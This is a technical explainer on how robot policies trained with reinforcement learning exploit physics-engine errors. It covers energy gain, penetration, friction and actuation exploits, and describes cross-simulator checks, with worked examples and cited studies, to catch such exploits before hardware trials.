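# Detecting physics exploits in simulated robot policies before hardware trials

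## What counts as a physics exploit

Engineers train many robot controllers in simulation, where thousands of copies of a robot can practice at once without being damaged by falls. The trained controller, or policy, turns the robot's observations into actions. A physics engine, a program such as MuJoCo, PhysX or Bullet, computes how the simulated bodies move and touch. Every engine approximates real physics, and training sometimes produces a physics exploit, which is behavior that scores well because of the approximation. For example, a limb may gain speed from an arithmetic error, or a gripper may hold an object that would slide out of real fingers. The exploit fails on the real robot, and Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues warn in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) that the failure can endanger the machine and anyone near it.

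### How an engine computes one time step

An engine advances the simulated world in time steps, usually of a few milliseconds or less. According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), a paper on a new contact engine, most robot simulators use each step to detect collisions, resolve the contacts, and then integrate the motion forward in time. Engines differ mainly in how they resolve contacts.

Take a walking robot whose foot comes down at 2 m/s, in an engine with a 5 ms time step. The engine starts from the position and velocity of every body. It compares their shapes and lists the pairs that touch or overlap. It adds up gravity, the springs and damping in the joints, and the motor torques, which it gets from the actuator model, the part of the simulation that turns a commanded action into the torque a joint delivers. It then solves for the contact forces that stop the listed pairs from moving further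 into each other, and for the friction between them. In the notation of MuJoCo's *Computation*, the documentation chapter on that engine's mathematics, the result has to satisfy

$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

where $M$ is the inertia of the robot's joints, $\dot{v}$ their acceleration, $c$ the gravitational, Coriolis and centrifugal forces, $\tau$ the motor and spring forces, and $f$ the contact forces, which $J^{T}$ converts into joint terms. Once the engine has the acceleration $a$, it moves everything forward by the step length $h$:

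$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,a_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_{t+h}$$

with $q$ for the positions.

The foot in the example moves 10 mm per step. If it is 1 mm above the floor when the engine checks for contacts, it may be 9 mm inside the floor at the next check. This overlap is called the penetration depth, and removing it is called depenetration. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of simulated robot benchmarks, describes two ways engines do this. PhysX pushes the bodies apart within the step, up to a speed limit that the user can set. MuJoCo spreads the correction over several steps. To clear 9 mm in a single 5 ms step, the foot has to move upward at 1.8 m/s, and no motor has done the work for that motion.

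Numerical integration can also create energy. The simplest rule, explicit Euler, updates the position with the old velocity instead of the new one. For a mass on a spring with angular frequency $\omega$, each step of length $h$ multiplies the energy by $1 + h^2\omega^2$. With a 1 ms step, a spring that oscillates once per second gains about 4 percent in energy over one second, while one that oscillates ten times per second ends up with about fifty times its initial energy. MuJoCo does not include explicit Euler and uses the version printed above, which keeps such a spring's energy bounded.

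### Why training finds the errors

Designers usually train policies in simulation with reinforcement learning. They write a reward, a number that the simulator computes at each moment from what the robot is doing. The score for a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones weighted less. The training algorithm records runs of the policy, called rollouts, and adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the average score, repeating this many thousands of times. A reward for forward speed is the same whether the speed came from a leg or from an arithmetic error in the simulator, so the adjustment favors both alike.

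*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists overlapping bodies, spurious impulses and contacts that stick when they should slide among the errors that reinforcement learning can favor. The simulator's time step, collision shapes, solver tolerance and contact softness determine which of these errors a policy can find.

Even errors that favor no behavior in particular make trained policies look better than they are. Suppose a hundred gaits would all score exactly 10 on the real robot, and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The best of the hundred will show a score of about 12.5 in simulation. With ten thousand gaits the winner shows almost 14. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, state the general result for simulators whose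 physical parameters $\xi$ (masses, friction coefficients, delays) come from a random distribution. Write $J(\theta,\xi)$ for the score of a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ for its average over $n$ sampled simulators. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big].$$

In every sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy. That policy's score, averaged over samples, equals its true value, so the average of the highest scores is at least that value. Muratore and colleagues call the difference the simulation optimization bias.

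The theorem covers random errors in parameters, not bugs in the collision code. Such a bug is arguably worse than a random error because it recurs in every rollout and training can move the policy toward it gradually. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning finds the region where the simulator is wrong in the policy's favor.

### Three cases from digital evolution

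Researchers in digital evolution ran into physics exploits long before today's robot policies. Their programs keep a population of designs, score each one with a "fitness function", and copy the best with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories of unexpected results, chosen from 90 submissions.

The best-known examples come from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. When Sims scored them on swimming, some lineages evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which moved them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The simulator used a simple Euler method, which was accurate enough for ordinary movement but accumulated errors in fast movement, and these errors gave the creatures extra energy to swim with. The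 spring arithmetic above shows why fast twitching was so effective. Creatures that Sims scored on jumping exploited a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air when corners of two of their own body parts touched in a certain way. After Sims fixed both errors, evolution produced other, physically sound ways of moving.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots built from cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time step so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected a collision. The engine then pushed them back out, making the creature vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Nobody had thought of body size as a way to control numerical accuracy. The researchers raised the minimum size, added damping at ground contact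 and changed how the simulator set the time step.

In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving control software for the brakes that stop aircraft when they land on a carrier. He got near-perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspicious. The evolved controllers applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and sometimes came out as zero. The controllers then got a perfect score because zero force put no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

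People submitted these stories because they were surprising, so the stories don't show how often exploits happen. The problem persists in current robot work. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), a study of very large training runs for robot control, reports that, consistently across its tasks, policies that exploit the simulator's contact dynamics transfer to hardware less well than policies that grasp cleanly and insert directly.

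### The definition and its limits

A physics exploit is a learned behavior that earns its score through a simulator error and would fail without it. The error can be in the scene as well as the physics engine. In *Into My Arms* (2026), a project on robots that move people from bed to wheelchair, the simulation fixed the wheelchair in place, and some policies pushed hard on it to help with the placement. A real chair would have tipped over. The engine correctly computed the physics of a fixed chair, but the behavior is still an exploit because it relied on the false assumption that the chair could not move.

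It can be hard to establish that a policy "would fail" on hardware. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained policies for a soft robotic fish in a fluid model where thrust depends only on the tail's speed at that instant. Tail speed is proportional to amplitude times frequency, so a 20-degree stroke once per second and a 2-degree flutter ten times per second produce the same thrust in the model. A policy that controlled the motor directly converged on the flutter. Only 44 percent of its tail-velocity power was below 4 Hz, compared with 92 percent in the recordings the team used to fit the fluid model. This looks like the behavior of Sims's swimmers, but it is only a suspected exploit because the team never ran the policy on the physical fish and says it cannot tell whether the gait would have worked. More simulation in the same fluid model would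 not settle the question.

A badly chosen reward can produce behavior that looks like a physics exploit but has a different cause. When Sims scored land creatures on average speed over ten seconds, they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over. A real tower would fall just as fast, so correcting the simulator's physics would not have removed the advantage. Sims had to change the scoring so that it began only after the creatures had time to settle. The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), on grasping with robot hands, uses "reward hacking" for policies that rely on unrealistic friction. Those policies would lose their score under correct friction, so they are physics exploits.

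Most simulator errors don't lead to an exploit and only make the policy worse. For example, simulators rarely model the battery, so a real robot may have less torque than the simulated one when the voltage sags. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) shows that a simulator error can have little effect on training. With a mass that was wrong by 10, 30 and 100 percent, its measure of learning progress was −90.8, −88.6 and −90.8, compared with −91.3 with the correct mass. The policy gained nothing from the error, but it may well perform poorly on hardware with the correct mass.

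It can be hard to tell an exploit from an ordinary modeling error, because a policy tuned to the wrong mass can also fail once the mass is corrected. Retraining in the corrected simulator separates the two cases fairly well. After an ordinary modeling error, the retrained policy reaches about the same score with the same kind of motion. After an exploit, the old motion no longer scores well, so the retrained policy either moves differently or scores lower.

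Simulator errors can also decide a rollout when no learning is involved. Zhou and colleagues use the term "contact artifact" for motion that starts at a contact and isn't explained by the robot's push or gravity, such as a can flying out of the basket where the robot has just placed it. The same ejections occurred in the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations. These cannot be exploits, because a script has not been optimized against the simulator's mistakes, and here they made the robot lose its score.

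Sometimes, though, an artifact helps a policy succeed. Zhou and colleagues tested LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video along with its actions, on five tasks with thin-walled containers. An artifact occurred in 59 rollouts, and 19 of those still passed. Sixteen of the 19 were on the can task, where an ejected can may land back in the basket. When the researchers replayed the 19 successes with gentler depenetration, 10 failed, so those ten had depended on a simulator error. It would still be odd to call them exploits, because a policy trained on this score would learn to avoid ejections: rollouts with an artifact succeeded 32 percent of the time, and rollouts without one 98 percent. An accurate success rate should exclude these ten lucky successes.

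Now suppose training had produced a policy that releases the can against the basket wall at just the angle that bounces it inside 90% of the time. That policy would be an exploit, even though a single rollout of it could look identical to one of the ten. The difference lies in what the policy does over many rollouts and whether the error raises its score on average, so one recording isn't enough to identify an exploit.

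### Five classes of exploit

It helps to sort exploits by what the score depends on.

| Class | What the score depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical energy gain | Mechanical energy that the calculation adds and no motor supplied | Sims's twitching swimmers |
| Overlap of solids | Bodies that sink into each other, or the depenetration that follows | Cheney's shrunken soft robots |
| Unrealistic grip or sliding | Contacts that hold where real surfaces would slip, or slip where they would hold | A hand that keeps hold of an object only through excessive friction |
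| Impossible actuation | Torque, speed or response that no real motor delivers | A commanded tail flutter too fast for the fish's motor to follow |
| Dependence on exact parameter values | A mass, friction coefficient or delay that the simulation holds perfectly constant | A balancing trick that works at a friction coefficient of 0.80 and fails at 0.78 (an invented case) |

Some cases fit more than one category. Cheney's creatures took their energy from depenetration, so an energy audit might flag them even though the error began with an overlap. Classifying each case by its earliest error is most useful, because that is the error an engineer has to fix. The wheelchair that could not move fits best under unrealistic grip or sliding, because a real chair would have slid or tipped. Feldt's brakes fit somewhat loosely under impossible actuation, because any realistic limit on braking force would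 have kept the number from overflowing.

Dependence on exact values is the class closest to ordinary modeling error. It counts as an exploit because the policy has learned to rely on something that is constant in the simulator but varies in reality. This happens easily when bodies touch. According to MuJoCo's documentation, tiny differences between two states grow quickly after contact, both in any rigid-body simulator and in the real world. A maneuver that relies on one precise sequence of impacts may therefore work every time in a deterministic simulation and almost never on a robot.

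Any of the five can come from a mistake in a single engine or from an assumption that many engines share, such as perfectly rigid bodies. Moving the policy to another simulator does not remove a shared assumption.

### What a check has to decide

The definition depends on what would happen without the error. Before a hardware trial, nobody knows which error to remove, or whether there is one, so a check has to rely on something observable. It can change part of the simulation in a way that a sound policy should tolerate, or it can search the rollouts for physically impossible quantities. Both kinds of check either flag the policy or pass it.

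A check for physics exploits can pass a policy that relies on one (a miss) or flag a sound policy (a false alarm). A miss can end with a broken robot, while a false alarm wastes an engineer's time or keeps a good policy from being tried on hardware.

A flag is more reliable when exploits are common. If 10 of 100 policies rely on an exploit, a check that misses 2 of those 10 and flags 9 of the 90 sound policies raises 17 flags, of which 8 are correct. If only 10 policies in 1,000 rely on an exploit, the same check raises about 107 flags, of which 8 are correct. When exploits are this rare, a laboratory that screens thousands of policies will spend most of its effort on false alarms unless somebody examines the flagged cases more closely.

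A policy is "sound" only in the sense that its score does not depend on an exploit. It can still fall over on hardware because the battery voltage drops or the simulated mass was wrong, so a failed hardware trial is not proof of an undetected exploit. To prove there was one, an engineer has to trace the failure to a particular simulator error and show that the policy's score in simulation came from that error.

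## Running the policy in a second physics engine

A policy that relies on an error in one physics engine should do worse in an engine without that error. Cross-simulator evaluation tests for this by running the trained policy, unchanged, in an engine that wasn't used in training. *Humanoid-Gym* (2024), a training framework for humanoid robots, included a tool for this check. Engineers trained a policy in IsaacGym, a fast NVIDIA simulator built on PhysX, and tested it in MuJoCo before putting it on a robot. According to *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer*, a guide for NVIDIA's newer training software, Isaac Lab, the check is essential before a robot trial. The guide also states, without giving figures, that policies that pass are much more likely to work on hardware.

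### Matching the two simulations

A difference in results can be attributed to the physics only if the engineer has made everything else the same. The engineer first matches the robot model's masses, inertias, joint limits and collision shapes, because differences in these can matter more than the choice of engine. When *∇Mimic* (2026) compared two simulators using the same humanoid model, the final policies' scores in the two agreed to within 0.001. Letting the robot's limbs collide with each other lowered a different policy's score from 0.87 to 0.75.

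Default values often cause problems. IsaacGym sets rotor inertia, the resistance of a motor's spinning parts to acceleration, to zero by default. *SKooP* (2026), a paper on legged robots, reports that this value causes failure in MuJoCo. With 0.005 kg m² there instead, none of its reported rollouts failed.

Next come the order and format of the numbers that the policy reads and writes. A policy receives joint angles as a plain list without names, and two simulators can list the joints of the same robot differently. NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases* describes such a difference between IsaacGym and IsaacSim, a later simulator. IsaacGym follows one limb to its end before starting the next, while IsaacSim lists all the joints at one level before moving down. For a robot with a waist, two hips and two knees, the orders would be:

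- IsaacGym: waist, left hip, left knee, right hip, right knee
- IsaacSim: waist, left hip, right hip, left knee, right knee

If nobody converts between the two joint orders, a command to bend the left knee moves the right hip. The robot soon falls, and on video this looks like a failure of balance or contact. Isaac Lab has the same problem when a policy moves between PhysX and Newton, a newer engine. It uses a file that lists every joint name in both orders to rearrange observations and actions. The supplied script assumes a walking task, so other tasks may need their own conversion.

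Orientations can go wrong in the same way. Both simulators describe an orientation with four numbers, but IsaacGym puts the one called *w* last and IsaacSim puts it first. An upright robot in IsaacSim has the orientation (1, 0, 0, 0), which a policy trained in IsaacGym would read as upside down.

Controller gains and actuator limits need the same care. IsaacSim's interface takes joint stiffness per degree, while IsaacGym takes it per radian. A stiffness of 50 N·m per radian is about 0.87 N·m per degree, so entering 50 in the per-degree field makes the joint about 57 times too stiff.

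The policy also has to act at the same rate and with the same delay in both simulators. In *From Language to Locomotion* (2025), the policy sends a humanoid robot a command every 20 ms, and each command takes 18 to 30 ms to arrive. A simulation that leaves out this delay applies each action about one control step earlier than one that includes it. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a set of tools for training humanoids, avoids some of these mismatches by using the same observation and control code in the second simulator and on the robot.

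Before running the policy, the engineer should use very simple motions to confirm that the two simulations match. The engineer can first put both robots in the same pose and compare the policy's observations number by number. The next step is to hold the robots in the air, move one joint at a time by a small angle, and compare the responses. With the stiffness error above, a lightly damped joint would oscillate about 7.6 times too fast (the square root of 57). Finally, the engineer can let both robots stand, and drop them from a few centimeters. The contacts won't match exactly, but the feet should carry the same weight and the robots should come to rest in similar poses.

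The number-by-number comparison of the policy's inputs is the most important step. *Porting NVIDIA Sonic to the AgiBot X2 Ultra*, a report by the AI model Claude Opus, Chekuri and colleagues, describes moving a humanoid policy from Isaac Lab to MuJoCo. The policy reads its target heading as six numbers from a rotation matrix. For a robot facing straight ahead, the training code's order gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the MuJoCo code's order gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The team's automated checks missed the error for months because they compared overall magnitudes, which don't depend on the order. The error also didn't show up in standing motions. On a walking test, the robot turned as much as 179.9 degrees away from its target heading, and one version of the policy fell after 2.22 seconds. With a one-line correction and no retraining, that version stayed up for 12.24 seconds.

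### Comparing the rollouts

The engineer then runs the policy closed-loop, so that it chooses each action based on what happens in the second engine. Replaying recorded actions open-loop works for the single-joint tests, but over a whole walk it would make the robot fall under many sound policies, because small differences between the engines accumulate and nothing corrects them.

Both engines should start from the same states, with the same commands, no random disturbances and the same definition of failure. The definition of failure is easy to overlook. *UniLab* (2026) is a training system that supports two engines. Its standard humanoid walking task ends an episode at a tilt of 25 degrees in MuJoCoUni and 35 degrees in MotrixSim. By default, a robot that leans by 30 degrees therefore fails in MuJoCoUni but continues in MotrixSim.

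Comparing only success rates can miss changes in how accurately a policy moves the robot. *UniLab* includes tests of Unitree G1 humanoid policies transferred between MotrixSim and MuJoCoUni in both directions, with 100 episodes per case. Policies that flip off a wall finished every episode in both engines, but their average joint position error rose from 4.5 to 6.0 cm when transferred from MotrixSim to MuJoCoUni, and from 4.3 to 6.2 cm in the other direction. On a shuttle run, success fell from 100 to 92 percent in one direction and from 97 to 91 percent in the other. Results for walking and dancing hardly changed.

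It also helps to know when the two rollouts diverge. At each moment, the engineer can measure the distance between the two robots' bodies and compare it with the spread among rollouts in the training engine that differ only in sensor noise. Suppose those training-engine rollouts stay within 2 cm of each other. If the two engines' rollouts agree to within 1 cm until 0.60 seconds but are 12 cm apart at 0.70 seconds, what happened between those times is worth examining closely.

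A difference between the engines in the first observation suggests an error in joint order or format. One that develops while the robot is in the air suggests wrong masses, gains or delays. One that begins at a landing suggests contact as the cause, although some divergence after contact is normal between any two engines.

### The same policies in four simulators

In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give an unusually full picture of how much results can vary. They trained policies for the G1 to imitate 14 motions from *ASAP* (2025), an earlier project on agile humanoid skills. They ran the policies in IsaacGym, IsaacSim, Genesis and MuJoCo, and used MuJoCo only for testing. A run failed if the average position error of the robot's body parts exceeded 0.5 m at any point. They did not randomize physical parameters in this experiment. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

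| Trained in | Run in IsaacGym | Run in IsaacSim | Run in Genesis | Run in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100.0 | 32.1 | 22.9 | 50.0 |
| IsaacSim | 14.3 | 95.7 | 60.0 | 3.6 |
| Genesis | 4.3 | 72.1 | 100.0 | 12.1 |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 40.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 |

Every percentage is a multiple of 1/140, which suggests ten runs per motion. The large gaps are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though a single motion that never transfers lowers a percentage by 7 points.

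Failure in a second engine does not prove that a policy relies on an exploit. That standard would flag most of these policies, and the result would depend on which engine the engineer chose. The policies trained only in IsaacSim, for example, perform passably in Genesis but very poorly in MuJoCo.

The tracking errors are harder to interpret. In MuJoCo, the IsaacGym policies succeeded far more often than the IsaacSim policies but had a larger average global position error (214 mm compared with 175 mm). Perhaps the failed runs ended before their errors could grow. Measuring the error over the same interval in every run would avoid this problem.

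Policies trained in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis at once succeeded in 92.9 percent of runs in IsaacGym, 100 percent in IsaacSim and 56.4 percent in MuJoCo. Lei and colleagues emphasize the 52.8-point gain in MuJoCo over training in IsaacSim alone, but the gain over training in IsaacGym alone is only 6.4 points. Training in several engines also leaves fewer for independent checks, since an engine used in training can't provide one afterwards.

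Domain randomization, which varies physical parameters during training, doesn't always prepare a policy trained in one engine for another. Lei and colleagues tested it on a single motion called "Kobe". With randomization, the policies trained in IsaacGym and in IsaacSim each succeeded in 10 percent of MuJoCo runs, even though the IsaacGym policy succeeded every time in Genesis. Training in IsaacGym and IsaacSim together also gave 10 percent in MuJoCo, while adding Genesis gave 100 percent. If these figures again come from ten runs each, 10 percent is a single success. Results from one motion are too limited to show how often randomization fails to prepare a policy for another engine.

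### Why IsaacGym and IsaacSim disagree

IsaacGym and IsaacSim both use PhysX, but their results agree less than those of some simulator pairs with different engines. The IsaacSim policies did better in Genesis than in IsaacGym, and the IsaacGym policies did better in MuJoCo than in IsaacSim. *ASAP* used IsaacSim as a stand-in for the real world when testing policies from IsaacGym.

Part of the explanation may be that the same engine can run with very different settings. NVIDIA lists several defaults that differ between IsaacSim and IsaacGym. IsaacSim applies an angular damping of 0.05, which slows a freely spinning body by about 5 percent each second, while IsaacGym applies none. IsaacGym caps a body's rotation at 64 radians per second, and IsaacSim caps it at 100. IsaacGym also caps a joint's speed at 100 radians per second, while IsaacSim's cap of about 17,000 is effectively no limit.

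The time step can change unnoticed between engines. In IsaacGym, a setting of 1/60 second with two substeps advances the simulation 8.3 ms at a time. IsaacSim always uses one substep, so the same setting produces steps of 16.7 ms unless the engineer halves it and adjusts the control rate to match. Step size can matter even within one engine. When *PhySA* (2026) retrained a walking policy in MuJoCo with a step of 1/60 second instead of 15 ms divided into five substeps, its measure of joint acceleration became nearly five times worse.

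Lei and colleagues aligned friction, contact settings, actuator models, gains, gravity and time steps, and they converted units, so the crudest mismatches in these settings probably don't explain the differences in their table. The differences could come from how the simulators solve for contact or from a setting that the alignment missed, and the success rates don't show which. Changing IsaacGym's remaining settings to IsaacSim's values one at a time would help identify the cause.

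### From a failed transfer to an exploit

Inferring an exploit from a failed transfer requires three assumptions: that only the physics differs between the two simulations, that a sound policy would tolerate that difference, and that the second engine is closer to reality where the two disagree. Any of these can be false.

When a policy fails in a second physics engine, the first rival explanation to rule out is a mismatch in setup. A good test is to bring the second engine's features into the training simulator and look for the same failure there. Claude Opus and colleagues did this after spending weeks adjusting their MuJoCo model, which built each foot from a cluster of small spheres, while their training simulation used a single mesh. In the training simulator, the most heavily trained policy normally completed all of its motions. It still did with extra joint friction or a different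 motor controller, but sphere feet cut its average progress to 49 percent. The team at first blamed nearly the whole gap on the feet, then withdrew that claim when it found a heading error. After the team fixed both problems and trained again, the robot stayed up for the full 30 seconds of the benchmark.

If changing one setting in the training engine, such as the foot shape, reproduces the failure, the second engine's physics isn't needed to explain it. The policy may still have been exploiting an inaccurate foot shape, so the engineer has to check which shape is closer to the real foot.

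When a policy uses cameras, switching simulators changes the images as well as the physics. *ROBOGATE* (2026) tested seven such models in IsaacSim after training on images from MuJoCo, and all of them failed completely, even with normal lighting and standard objects. The paper lists reliance on MuJoCo's contact behavior as a possible cause. But the rendering, object shapes and workspace also changed, and six of the seven failed mainly by missing the object, which seems more like a vision problem. Computing the motion in the second engine while rendering it with the training simulator would separate these explanations.

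*Tabero* (2026) reports a transfer between the same two families of simulator. When the robot stayed the same, success on one group of tasks was 0.86 in MuJoCo and 0.83 in Isaac Lab. It fell to between 0.07 and 0.42 with a different gripper.

A policy can fail in a second physics engine without having exploited the first, because some legitimate behavior has little margin for error. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) replaced Bullet with IsaacGym in a simulation where a robot takes objects from a person. An existing policy's success rate fell below 20 percent, and it often missed the object or caught only part of it. The study's own method lost less, and part of its loss came from a component that started the grasp at the wrong time, which can cause a failure without any exploit.

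To test for fragility, the engineer can apply small pushes and parameter changes in the training engine, roughly as large as the differences between the two engines. A fragile policy will fail under these changes. A policy that survives them but always fails at the same contact in the second engine is more likely to be using an exploit. A policy that depends on one exact parameter value can look merely fragile, so it helps to change the parameters separately as well as together. Retraining in the second engine, like retraining in a corrected simulator, is slower but more informative.

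When MuJoCo is the second engine, it may be closer to reality than the first in many cases, but this depends on the settings and the task. Researchers often assume that it is. *From Language to Locomotion*, for example, cites the 2024 humanoid framework for the view that MuJoCo has more realistic dynamics than IsaacGym.

*A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) ran one policy in both IsaacGym and MuJoCo, on a four-legged robot with an arm. In IsaacGym, the robot's heading oscillated from side to side. In MuJoCo, with default friction settings, its feet slid even while it stood still. Raising one solver setting from 1 to 100 almost eliminated the sliding and made tracking look smoother, but only by giving the feet unrealistic traction. Neither engine's results were a reliable check on the other's. Contact artifacts in the second engine, such as the ejections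 that Zhou and colleagues recorded, can also make a sound policy fail.

Tests with known answers help check the second engine and its setup. For example, a block on a slope with a friction coefficient of 0.5 should start to slide at about 27 degrees. A policy that already works on the real robot is a better test, because if it fails in the second engine, the engine or its setup is at fault. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) validated its MuJoCo model against hardware before using it to prepare behaviors from Isaac Lab for the robot. A failure in a model validated this way is much harder to blame on the simulator.

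These tests can make a failure in the second engine stronger evidence of an exploit. Suppose 10 of 100 policies rely on an exploit, and 9 of those fail in the second engine. If 36 of the 90 sound policies also fail, only 9 of the 45 failures, or 20 percent, involve an exploit. If the tests trace 32 of those 36 failures to other causes, 9 of the remaining 13, or about 69 percent, involve an exploit, provided that the tests don't also rule out real exploits.

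For the failures that remain, the moment when the two engines diverge suggests which simulator error to look for. Changing only the suspected feature in the training engine then shows whether the score disappears. Zhou and colleagues built a suitable tool that replays a recorded episode exactly and then reruns it with one solver parameter changed.

### Comparisons with real robots

*Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) provides the clearest support for the check. The team trained policies in IsaacGym to dig obstacles out of soil, then tested them in OperaSim, which models soil more accurately, and on a real excavator. In both tests, policies trained with full domain randomization succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, while those trained without randomizing the parameters that mattered most succeeded less than 20 percent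 of the time.

The second engine therefore predicted the hardware result, at least for a difference this large, even though the obstacles were logs and rocks in OperaSim and I-shaped and L-shaped objects on the real site. A simple controller that aimed at the obstacle's center also stayed below 20 percent in both places, but the cause was a poor strategy rather than an exploit, since it often pushed the obstacle out of the work area.

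Lei and colleagues give much less evidence from hardware. They ran policies trained in several simulators on a real G1 and report that every deployment succeeded, but they give no trial counts or tracking errors. They also report no hardware runs of the policies trained in a single simulator. Unlike the policies in the table, those run on the robot had been trained with domain randomization. These results therefore don't show whether the policies that succeeded in 3.6 percent of MuJoCo runs would have failed on the robot.

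Claude Opus and colleagues compared MuJoCo and hardware more directly, using the same policy and control code for both. Across three recordings, joint angles differed by 3.9 to 7.3 degrees (root mean square), but in one walk with a turn, the simulated and real robots' final headings differed by more than 160 degrees. A gantry held the real robot while the simulated one moved freely, so the team couldn't tell whether foot contact caused the difference. Close agreement in joint angles on a supported robot is weak evidence that the simulator models contact accurately, and many exploits arise from contact.

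*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) also tested robot programs written by AI coding agents, both between simulators and on hardware. The programs succeeded in 26 of 30 hardware trials. But the agents had first revised them using about ten minutes of practice on the robot per task, so the trials didn't test whether an unchanged policy carries over.

### Which exploits the check catches

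Cross-simulator evaluation is best at catching errors that come from how one engine computes motion and contact. A policy that gains speed from depenetration in PhysX will get a different push in MuJoCo. A grip that holds only because of one engine's friction approximation may slip in another. Sims's twitching swimmers would probably have lost their extra speed in an engine with a better integration rule.

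The check is much less likely to catch errors that the engineer copies across while matching the simulations. If the training simulation has no torque limit, a carefully matched second simulation won't have one either. The wheelchair that couldn't move in the first simulation won't move in the second. One remedy is to run the policy twice in the second engine, first with the matched values to test the engine, and then with the real robot's limits and a realistic scene to test the assumptions that went into both simulations.

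Changing more than the physics engine makes the results harder to interpret. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moved a mug-grasping policy from PhysX to Newton and simplified the collision shapes of the finger pads and handle to get stable contact. This was reasonable for testing whether the policy still approached the handle and closed the gripper at the right time. It is less useful for detecting exploits, because a grip that relied on the original shapes could fail, or a bad grip could start to hold, for reasons unrelated to the engine.

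A policy that exploits an exact parameter value often fails in a second physics engine, but this check alone can't distinguish it from a policy that is fragile without exploiting the simulator. Passing doesn't rule out an exploit either, since both engines can share the same error.

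## When two simulators share the same mistake

Two physics engines can share an error, and a policy that exploits it can pass in both. A pass in the second engine is therefore weaker evidence that the policy is free of exploits when more of the likely exploits rely on shared errors.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one policy in five relies on an exploit. Sound policies pass in the second engine 90 percent of the time, and policies that exploit an error specific to the first engine pass 10 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 policies, 800 are sound, and 720 of those pass. If every exploit is specific to the first engine, 20 of the 200 exploiting policies also pass, so 20 of the 740 passing policies, or 2.7 percent, rely on an exploit.

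Now suppose that half of the exploits, 100 policies, use errors present in both engines and always pass. Ten of the other 100 also pass, so the chance rises to 110 in 830, or about 13 percent. If all the exploits used shared errors, the chance would be about 22 percent, slightly higher than the 20 percent before the test, because the test would have removed only sound policies.

Adding a third engine with the same pass rates doesn't help if it shares the other two engines' errors. If the engines share no errors and results in the two extra engines are independent, a pass in the third engine lowers the chance of an exploit from 2.7 to 0.3 percent. If all three engines share the errors behind half of the exploits, the chance stays at about 13 percent.

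### What two simulations have in common

Nobody knows what fraction of exploits are shared, but an engineer can list what two simulations have in common. The exploits in this table are invented.

| Shared element | An exploit that could pass in both engines |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rigid bodies | Balancing an object on a fingertip that would deform in reality |
| Coulomb friction with one fixed coefficient | Holding a dusty box as firmly as a clean one |
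| Simplified collision shapes | Hooking a finger on an edge that the real handle doesn't have |
| Robot description file | Swinging an arm that is heavier in reality than in the file |
| Actuator model | A jump that needs more torque than the real motor can deliver |
| Collision or solver code | A launch caused by a bug in that code |

Modern tools make several of these easy to share. According to Isaac Lab's *Solver Comparison*, a guide to moving tasks between engines, most tasks use the same file for the robot and scene in every engine. NVIDIA also advertises that users can keep the same actuator configurations when they switch. Reusing these files and settings saves work, but any errors in them carry over to the new engine.

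Engines from different developers can even run the same collision code. *Contact Models in Robotics*, a survey by Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), lists MuJoCo, Bullet, Drake and ODE as users of one open-source collision library, libccd. The survey also notes that most robot simulators advance in fixed time steps because predicting the instant of every collision would take too much computation. Such simulators can't entirely prevent objects from penetrating each other, so an exploit like that of Cheney's sinking soft robots is possible in many of them.

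Two simulators can run independently written software and still share assumptions. The collision bug that threw Sims's creatures into the air was a mistake in one program, so another team's engine would probably not contain it, even if both teams had started from the same equations. Treating the wheelchair as immovable was an assumption about the scene, and rewriting the software would not remove it. An engineer can also change an assumption without changing the software, for example by giving the gripper more detailed collision shapes in the training engine.

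### Which laws of contact each engine relaxes

Le Lidec and colleagues start from three laws that describe contact between rigid bodies. Here, $f_N$ and $f_T$ are the parts of the contact force perpendicular and parallel to the surface, $u_N$ is the speed at which the surfaces separate, and $u_T$ is the sliding velocity.

The Signorini condition allows surfaces to push on each other but not pull, and only while they are not separating:

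$$0 \le f_N \;\perp\; u_N \ge 0$$

Here $\perp$ means that at least one of the two quantities is zero. Coulomb's law limits friction to a multiple $\mu$ of the perpendicular force, $\|f_T\| \le \mu f_N$. The maximum dissipation principle makes friction act directly against any sliding, at full strength:

$$f_T = -\mu f_N \frac{u_T}{\|u_T\|}$$

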